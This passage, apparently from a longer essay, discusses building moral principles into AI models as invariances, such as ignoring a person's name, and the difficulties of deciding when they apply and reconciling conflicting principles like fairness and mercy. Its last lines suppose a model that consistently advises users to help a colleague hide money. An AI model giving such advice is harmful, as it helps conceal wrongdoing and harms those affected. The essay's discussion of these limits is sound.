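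Deciding when the principle applies is harder. If someone has assaulted Ahmed, his name might be a reason to ask whether the attack was racially motivated, and a model that never received the name could not use it. The developer would need a rule for when a name matters, and that rule is itself a moral judgement. Most principles don't even have a list of transformations to start from. What a murderer ate doesn't usually affect how wrong the murder was, but it might be evidence if the victim was poisoned at the same meal.

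Principles can also conflict, as treating everyone alike may with giving extra help to those who need it. Researchers can combine rotations with shifts because they know exactly what happens when one follows the other, but they have no comparable rule for combining fairness with mercy. A model forced to satisfy both exactly might have to ignore the facts that the two principles treat differently.

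Even a successful version would guarantee only consistency. A model that advised every user to help the colleague hide the money would still satisfy the principle about names.
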